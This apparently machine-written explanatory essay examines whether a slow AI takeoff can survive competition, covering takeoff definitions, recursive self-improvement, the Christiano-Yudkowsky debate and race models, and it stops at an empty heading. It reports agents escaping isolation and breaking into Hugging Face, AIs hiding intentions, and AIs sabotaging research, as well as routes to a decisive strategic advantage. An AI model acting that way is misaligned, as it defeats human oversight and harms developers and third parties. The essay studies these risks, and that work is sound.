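# Whether a slow AI takeoff can survive competition once AI speeds up its own development

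## What a slow takeoff is and how competition bears on it

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued for decades about how long that period will last and whether people could steer it. Its length matters because most safeguards take time. Legislatures take years to pass laws, and engineers learn what is wrong with a system largely by using it. During a slow takeoff, people could correct mistakes that they would hardly have time to notice during a fast one.

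The speed of a takeoff depends partly on how much companies and governments choose to spend on AI and how cautiously they choose to release it. Their rivals influence these choices, so some people who would prefer a slow takeoff doubt that anyone can deliver one. How good their reasons are depends on what "slow" means, and the word has at least three meanings in this debate.

### Three meanings of "slow"

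The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in calendar time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These categories are so wide that a three-year transition counts as moderate, although most governments would find it very quick.

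Bostrom set the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to "optimization power", the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter. Competition raises the effort because rivals spend more when they fear falling behind. An AI system that works on its own improvement raises it further. Bostrom expected the effort to grow during takeoff and thought the difficulty would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

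Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, focused instead on whether the change comes gradually. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He expected a slow takeoff, arguing that weaker AI systems are easier to build than stronger ones and nearly as useful. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world would be changing very quickly before the fastest growth began.

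History mostly fits the gradual pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which world output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none after 3000 BC. This is only weak evidence that an AI takeoff would be gradual, because estimates of output that far back are rough and none of the technologies that drove later growth could do research.

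A gradual takeoff can be short. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes progress that jumps from progress that is fast but continuous, two things that people often confuse. If the output of AI research doubled every month, without any jumps, it would be about four thousand times larger after a year.

World output is also an awkward measure because, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI could develop smoothly yet make little difference to the economy until it was about to transform it. Suppose that AI accounts for half a percent of world output, that AI output grows tenfold each year, and that all other output stays constant. Total output then rises by 4.5 percent in the first year and 43 percent in the second, and it quadruples in the third. Annual figures would show output doubling within one year without first having doubled over four years, so Christiano's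 test would class the takeoff as fast even though AI output grew at a steady rate. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by measuring the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

A takeoff can also be slow because someone holds it back. Recent calls for pacing refer to this kind of slow takeoff. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and added, "Progress will still seem fast." A takeoff of this kind might last only a few years. It is slow compared with the takeoff that would have happened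 without pacing, which nobody can observe.

People who want a slow takeoff often want more than one of these things at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an essay about artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities. It presents the case that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so starting earlier could be worthwhile if it makes the transition longer and smoother. This reasoning holds only if the transition stays long and smooth once it has begun, and competition is the main reason to doubt that it would.

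### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The other reason for doubt long predates today's AI companies. The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it (quoted in Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) also held that human survival depended on building the machine early.

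Good's reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Each machine might take ten years to design a better successor. An explosion requires either large improvements or a short generation time (the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helped to build). The machines' ability to find improvements must also grow at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper concentrates on software because developers can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years.

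Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. The effect can be tiny, as in an imaginary case from *Superintelligence 6*. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours on searches. The company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The effect is much stronger past what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which most of a system's further improvement comes from its own work.

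Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how AI took on more of the company's own work. Staff wrote code and documents by hand until 2023, when they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a final stage in which an AI system designs and develops its successor unaided. It gives no date for that stage.

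Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticizes the term "recursive self-improvement" as speculative and asks what the "self" refers to. The question is fair at present, because what improves is a company with its staff, models and data centers. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic concedes that counting them overstates the gain in productivity.

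The speed of AI development depends heavily on how much of the work AI does, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. This is known as Amdahl's law. If AI did four fifths of the work of building a model instantly, the remaining fifth would still limit the speed-up to a factor of five. Anthropic ran into this when Claude began to write most of its code and human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic thought the most likely future was one in which AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, so human work would still limit the pace. Without people in the loop, the remaining limits would be experiments that take a long time and compute, the computing power used to train AI models, run them and test research ideas.

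### The argument from competition

Put together, these ideas yield an argument against expecting a slow takeoff:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Whoever goes faster gains money or power.
3. Nobody can bind their rivals to go slowly.
4. Containment, which means keeping an AI system cut off from the outside world, does not hold.
5. So a slow, controlled transition is unlikely.

The claim that AI speeds up AI research counts mainly against a takeoff that is long in calendar time. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The same paper lists factors that would limit the speedup: good ideas become harder to find, experiments use up compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and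 a training run can take three months or more. Takeoff could still be gradual, since research can accelerate smoothly. But the faster the laboratories move, the less time the wider economy has to complete a four-year doubling first.

Developers have a motive to move fast because speed brings money or power. A company that automated its research would have a major edge over its competitors, and Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. This pressure makes a deliberately slowed takeoff especially hard to sustain, and it also draws in investment, which shortens the time a takeoff takes. But competition could well make the takeoff more gradual. Companies competing for customers tend to sell each improvement as soon as it is good enough, so the world sees many intermediate systems. If developers instead kept their best systems for internal or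 military use, the public would see fewer, larger steps.

The premise that a developer cannot bind its rivals matters for deliberate restraint and little else. Anthropic accepts much of this premise. In its view, a company that paused alone would change who leads without bringing about wider deliberation, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. But it also said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The premise therefore rests on the difficulty of inspection and enforcement, and an effective law or treaty would make it false.

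A developer with a comfortable lead might hold the takeoff back without anyone else's consent by building a very capable system, keeping it contained and studying it for as long as necessary. The plan fails if the system gets out. In July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues cite the episode as a warning about more capable systems.

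Two of the four premises, the rewards of speed and the lack of any means to bind rivals, could defeat deliberate restraint even if AI contributed nothing to its own development, as in an ordinary arms race. The takeoff might still last decades if the research proved hard enough. Self-improvement raises the stakes because a lead of a few months may then widen. Reliable containment would help a developer who wanted to wait, but it would not stop a rival from continuing. None of the premises implies that progress will come in jumps, so someone who means "gradual" by "slow" can accept all four and reject the conclusion.

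### Where matters stand, and what evidence there is

In December 2026 AI does much of the work of AI development at the leading companies, but people still direct it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in November the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. In September Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, judged that the gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it. Leaders of rival companies have called for restraint, but Martin thinks their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the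 next one, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposes a law that would make every company wait longer, 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so all the evidence on the argument is indirect. Game theory can show when sensible rivals would race and what changes would lead them to stop, but not whether the heads of real companies face the payoffs in the model. Growth models can show how productive extra research effort must be for progress to keep accelerating after AI research is fully automated, but the estimates that go into them rest on limited data and simplified assumptions.

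The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from measurements inside AI companies. These measurements cover only present systems, and the companies control access to them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For containment, the most direct evidence comes from security tests and incidents. A single escape proves that escape is possible, but even a long period without one is little evidence about a more capable system.

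The best evidence on whether rivals can restrain each other is what companies and states have done, especially when they had to give something up. A delayed training run is better evidence than an essay in favor of delay. Arms control offers a longer record, including treaties that worked, but inspectors could count missiles more easily than they can yet count training runs. Even if restraint is possible, researchers still have to estimate how many months a waiting period or a limit on compute would add, and whether anyone would use those months to make the next system safer.

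## The argument that rivalry forces speed, and the replies to it

The claim that nobody can make their rivals go slowly is decades old. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that if machines more intelligent than people are possible, people will build them, even if every government in the world understands and fears the threat. He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so compelling that a law or custom against such machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first.

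He offered no historical cases, and his claim is more about bans than speed. If the leading country banned a technology, another might take the lead, but it would start from further behind, so the ban could still delay the technology by years. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range wide enough to allow for such a delay.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or building rules into them. Vinge considered confinement impractical. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous machine. This argument applies to any safety measure that reduces performance.

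This is only partly right, because buyers also want machines that follow instructions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems in automated research. Difficulties with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) may therefore slow progress by themselves. Competition also gives a company a strong reason to fix a coding agent that deletes its customers' files. The company has much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would fall mostly on other people, and a rival that skips this cost gains on it.

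The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), argued in stages that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond human level and then to AI far beyond it. He also considered "defeaters", circumstances that would interrupt this sequence, such as a shared decision not to build the next machine. People might not choose to hold back, even if they could. On this view, progress continues unless somebody prevents it, and prevention has to last, since one group that resumed work could restart the sequence. But Chalmers claimed little about dates. In *The Singularity*, "before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect takeoff to take a long time.

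### Bostrom's front-runner

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power, the effort applied to improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of making it smarter. Rivals who spend more raise optimization power. The shape of the growth then depends on recalcitrance. If the system's contribution to its own improvement is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time that could be long. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes less time than the last, and intelligence in the equation approaches infinity at a finite date.

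The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that, in Bostrom's example of this accelerating growth, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then, and the important question is how far intelligence would grow before it does.

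The equation also shows why a lead could matter more after the crossover than before it. Before the crossover, most of the leading system's improvement comes from the outside world. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's next chapter, remarked that the rest of the world must be improving about as fast during that period. After the crossover, most of the improvement comes from a system that only one project owns, so a lead of a few months can widen.

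Bostrom calls the possible result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for one project to dominate the world. He thought one project would probably gain it in a fast or moderate takeoff, but acknowledged that a slower one would give others more time to compete. The prospect of such an advantage makes rivalry more intense. A company may wait even if it expects to lose some sales, but a government probably will not if it expects to lose its independence.

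Participants in the discussion tested the idea on the Manhattan Project. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace thought American domination was plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large part of the world and that a small group would have found it much harder.

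In the same discussion, Christiano said that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. If a company did come to dominate the economy, he thought governments were more likely to seize its assets than the reverse. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company that had held 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this was unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

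### One project or many

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it could, while Hanson thought that many projects would advance together.

Hanson argued that an intelligent system has many parts, and most advances improve one of them a little. A team can sell or license such an advance, and if it does neither, others will often copy it. Each project therefore gets most of its improvements from outside. To overtake the rest of the world, a project working alone would have to improve faster than all the others do while trading with each other. Hanson also cited farming and industry, which each sped up growth enormously without any single inventor or workshop capturing most of the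 gain.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would create a feedback loop, with each improvement helping it make the next. Human brains had improved technology for centuries, but technology had not redesigned the brains. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him arguing that such a loop should either peter out or explode, because only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would keep it at a moderate pace. He summed this up by saying that computer power was growing exponentially with people doing the research, so it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once computers did the research.

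The two men were partly answering different questions. Feedback can make progress explode without favoring any one project, because the loop can run through a whole industry in which companies use each other's chips, papers and models. Hanson's argument depends on improvements spreading, which rivalry can help or hinder. Companies let the public use their models to win customers, but companies and governments keep their methods secret when they fear a rival will gain a decisive advantage. Today's frontier developers sell access to their models but publish little about how they train the best ones. Hanson's case against a single winner weakens as developers come to see the contest as winner-takes-all, because they then have more reason to keep their improvements secret.

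### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that competition is a reason to expect no sudden jump. He observed that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it well. Most technologies combine many small innovations and work tolerably well without some of them. As a rule of thumb, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that if a team can do something well in a year, somebody can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years.

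He then argued that many teams will try to build very capable AI because it would be worth a great deal of money. A slightly worse version would be worth nearly as much, so a team that could build one would not wait long to release it, and if it did, a competitor would probably release one first. By the time the best system arrives, the world will already have a series of slightly worse versions. These would already have brought growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so the best system would add only a little.

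The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Before AI makes research ten times faster, a weaker AI makes it twice as fast, and before that an even weaker one makes it 10 percent faster. Each system helps build the next, so research speeds up gradually before human-level AI arrives, rather than suddenly when it does.

The history of technology suggests when competition prevents sudden jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Early guns were worse than crossbows in most respects, and gunsmiths improved them gradually over centuries. Powered flight came abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Nuclear weapons came abruptly despite an enormous effort, because physics allows no weak version of a chain reaction. AI is too valuable for anyone to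 neglect, so competition rules out a jump like the one in aircraft, but not one like the one in nuclear weapons. If intelligence has a critical threshold, rivals will reach it sooner, but progress will still jump when they do.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thought there probably was such a threshold. He replied to Christiano's essay in 2021, in an exchange the two then published. He agreed that every breakthrough has precursors. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was nearly critical an hour before it became critical. But he denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have even 10 percent of the impact. By his estimate, chimpanzees share at least 95 percent of the makeup of a human brain, but no chimpanzee has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, contained little that was new to AI but still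 broke the trend in playing strength.

Some of his thresholds depend on conditions outside the AI. He argued that an AI that can conceal 95 percent of its intentions from its operators would have reason to wait, whereas one that can conceal all of them could act. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if bureaucracy accounts for most of the delay. For such reasons, he expected weaker AI to have little effect on the economy. In his main scenario, world output keeps growing at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

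These examples show that Christiano's inference can fail, and Yudkowsky said he had trouble thinking of a clear case in which it held. But a few chosen examples cannot show that it usually fails, and the most striking one involves no competition. Evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful across many tasks, whereas AI companies work hard to make their products broadly useful and would notice if a small change helped a lot. Yudkowsky answered that evolution turned something like a chimpanzee into a human with relatively few genetic changes, so small changes in design can evidently produce very broad abilities, whoever makes them and for whatever reason.

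Events since 2021 have so far fitted Christiano's account better. Companies have sold each generation of AI despite obvious flaws, and Anthropic's models wrote most of its code before they could run its research. AI has sped up AI research a little before speeding it up a lot. We can't infer from this whether a threshold lies further ahead, because someone who believes in one would also expect a smooth record up to that point.

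Yudkowsky's account also includes rivalry. He imagined operators who notice an early sign of deception, stop, and try to fix the system. He expected them to fail, then either carry on anyway or watch someone else do so. The gradual progress Christiano predicts would provide more such warnings, but their value depends on whether anyone can act on them while competitors keep going.

### Gradual progress on a shorter calendar

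Even if Christiano is right about jumps, there may not be much time. A research program that would take ten years if people did all the work still takes ten if AI doesn't help until the end. If AI doubles the pace from the halfway point, the second half takes two and a half years and the whole program takes seven and a half. The gradual path is shorter because AI helps earlier. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reaches the same conclusion for AI in general, provided that the research is equally hard on the gradual and discontinuous paths. It also predicts that progress will be about equally fast on both paths once AI is well beyond human level.

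A gradual path therefore gives people more experience with powerful AI before it reaches human level, but not necessarily more time afterwards. Competition shortens the path further because each product that sells helps to pay for the next. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In 2023, Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do them all, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

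Christiano also expected rapid change. According to Kokotajlo (2019), he described the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". At ten times the speed, a century of industrial change would take ten years, and at a hundred times, one year. During the original revolution, parliaments took decades to regulate factory work.

His argument gives even less support to the hope of a deliberately restrained takeoff. The argument depends on developers releasing each version as soon as it is useful, for fear that a competitor will release one first. If they all agreed to wait, systems might improve a lot between releases. A regulator who wanted a takeoff both slow and gradual would have to limit how fast capabilities improve while still letting the public see and use the intermediate systems.

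Gradual progress does help restraint in one way, because accidents with weaker systems provide evidence that can persuade governments to act before stronger ones exist. Yudkowsky was skeptical and pointed to Covid. He complained that by September 2021 American regulators were still moving slowly, and rich countries that had most of the vaccine they needed were not rushing to build more factories. The example shows that governments may not respond to a visible emergency in the way specialists want. But governments had also closed schools and borders within weeks in early 2020, so it hardly shows that they cannot act quickly.

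### Winning a gradual race

Many people took Christiano's view to mean that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals would always be close behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disputed this in a 2019 essay. He accepted the slogan about the Industrial Revolution but argued that the chance that one project could take over the world was still at least 30 percent.

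He began with war, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the combined forces of 1910. A 30-year lead would thus have been decisive in the industrial era, although nobody had one. If change comes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

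He thought a project could get such a lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In his simple model, each project decides whether to publish its innovations or keep them private, and everyone can use the published ones. The project with the most private innovations is ahead, even if the others together produce far more. He expected leaks and spying to grow only slightly while research sped up greatly, because people would still run the companies. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors had also shown patience with DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year.

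Kokotajlo promised an improved version of *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* but never wrote it. While preparing a reply to his critics, he decided that the original argument "made a big mistake", according to a later note on the essay. So the essay and its estimate of 30 percent should carry little weight as a forecast.

A simple calculation, separate from Kokotajlo's own verdict, shows how much his model depends on the starting position. If the leading project makes 11 innovations a month, its closest rival makes 10, and both keep everything secret, then after two years the leader is 24 innovations ahead, which is less than two and a half months of the rival's work. Secrecy here preserves a lead but builds one only slowly. A large lead requires a head start, a much faster rate of work, or strong feedback from past innovations to future ones. Kokotajlo mentioned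 this feedback but left it out of the model for simplicity. Faster research also helps the rival rediscover what the leader is hiding, so leads measured in months may shrink as research speeds up.

One of the essay's points holds despite these problems. The whole field's abilities can rise gradually while the gap between its leader and the rest grows, so evidence for gradual progress is not evidence that power will stay dispersed. The essay also mentions a use for a decisive lead that most discussions of racing overlook. A project that had aligned its AI could decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects. But the project would first have to win the race, and every competitor could use the same plan to justify hurrying.

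### Doubts about the growth

All these arguments depend on the assumption that AI doing AI research would produce rapid growth, and Thorstad denies that anyone has shown this. He disputes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will go through sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this claim so extraordinary that only very strong evidence could support it, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

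His best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies brought more than forty new drugs to the American market per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies made up the difference with money and staff. This undermines the historical example behind Bostrom's most explosive model. Bostrom had asked readers to imagine that roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, which would mean that improvement was getting easier.

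Thorstad also expects bottlenecks of the kind that Amdahl's law describes, and physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He is right to warn about extrapolation. A 1960 model fitted past growth in the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed instead.

His remaining reason is weaker. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reserve modeling. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. But the chess and Go results are Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether intelligence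 has grown linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support of this claim, Chalmers argued that Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when discoveries are easiest. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

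Together, these objections make growth over many orders of magnitude look doubtful, but they are less of an obstacle to a takeoff that is merely too quick to steer. Thorstad allows that declining research productivity may not seriously hinder progress "a hop, skip or jump" beyond present knowledge, and a few years of such progress might take AI well past human experts. In the chip industry, rivalry offset diminishing returns for four decades. Ideas became much harder to find, but companies that fell behind lost their customers, so they all spent more and the industry kept to its schedule. If AI systems can replace scarce researchers, AI developers will be able to increase their research effort much faster than chipmakers could, though not their supply of chips or electricity.

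Thorstad's critique is strongest against the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, because Bostrom needed explosive growth to explain how one project could dominate everyone else. Thorstad points out that slower growth gives other projects more time to compete and people more time to learn and react. But it also leaves ordinary commercial and military competition in place, so there is still pressure to hurry even if no one can win outright.

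### Whether AI would want to improve itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), doubts a different premise. Writers on AI risk usually suppose that a capable AI with almost any goal would improve itself, because greater ability would help it reach that goal. Salib replies that such an AI would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor, which might want something else and be powerful enough to get it.

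He illustrates this with an AI trained to make paper clips. Training rewarded it for bending metal into the right shape, so it came to value bending metal. It now trains a better version of itself on the same reward. The new version discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. By the designers' standard this is an improvement, but the original AI has created a powerful competitor for metal. It could not have avoided this by copying its values into the successor, because those values are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

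Salib's prediction depends on AI acquiring three abilities in order of difficulty: recognizing the danger of a misaligned successor, building a better AI, and aligning that AI with its own goals. Most people can grasp the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects that an AI of roughly human ability would decline to improve itself until it had solved alignment, and that progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

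Salib's argument has gaps even for an AI that acts on its own. Running the same system on faster hardware would leave its goals mostly unchanged, and he accepts that this form of improvement is relatively low-risk. A race could also arise among AI systems. Salib suggests they might avoid one more easily than people can, by showing each other their code or by recognizing exact copies of themselves, but this assumes they can understand each other's code.

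The larger difficulty is that companies, not AI systems, decide what to train next. Salib accepts that people could push AI beyond human level without self-improving AI, possibly by running millions of human-level copies together. He also says that his argument doesn't cover people using AI tools to improve AI, which would be a serious danger. Current practice is close to that excluded case. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, observes that AI already speeds up much of the work of building the next model, while people remain necessary for some steps. He names four new companies working on recursive self-improvement, including one called Recursive.

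Conitzer also ran a small experiment in which he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further guidance, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many and seems to have had some success. The experiment is not a fair test of Salib's prediction, because the new model was far weaker than the system that built it and could hardly have threatened it. But it does show that a system will do this kind of work on request, whatever a purely self-interested agent would prefer.

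For Salib's argument to slow a takeoff driven by companies, AI systems would have to refuse such work or sabotage it. He considers this possible and suggests that they might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. But a system able to do this undetected could also deceive its developers for worse reasons. A developer that detected the refusal or sabotage would treat it as a defect and try to train it away. Any developer that didn't would have to compete with others whose models did the work.

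## Game-theory models of a race between developers

A developer's best choice depends partly on what its rivals do. A company might spend six more months on testing if every competitor did the same, but refuse to do it alone. Game theory studies such choices mathematically. A model specifies the players, their options and how much each player values each outcome. Researchers then usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, although the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

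### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and many later papers on AI races refer back to it. Each team's capability, c, is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an upper limit, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s, whatever precautions the other teams took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

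A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions.

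Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

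Enmity raises the danger in every case in the table except one, in which two teams know nothing about capability and take full precautions at either level of enmity. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A small µ is also dangerous, because teams then differ little in capability and the one that takes the fewest precautions tends to win. As µ approaches 0, all teams abandon precautions. The technology largely determines µ, though researchers could favor methods of building AI in which skipping precautions saves little time.

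More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and if capability matters a lot, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With µ (the importance of capability) at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to be less careful by the size of the capability gap between them. If the gap is large, the gamble isn't worth it and the leader can be safe. If the gap is small, the leader has to cut precautions until the runner-up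 no longer wants to compete. At an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. Frontier developers sell their models, so rivals can test them soon after release. The leading companies are therefore probably closer to this case than to one in which teams know nothing about each other's capabilities.

This finding applies to knowledge of how capable rivals are. It does not show that inspections are harmful, because inspectors would check whether rivals had kept an agreement, and teams in the model cannot make agreements. Teams also cannot decline to build the AI. Because one of them always finishes and the model does not represent time, it addresses how careful the winner is, not how long a takeoff lasts.

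*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) later modeled the trade-off for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. The paper finds that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances, which agrees with the usual result in the older model. Consolidation would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology, a drawback that neither result takes into account.

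### A two-player example

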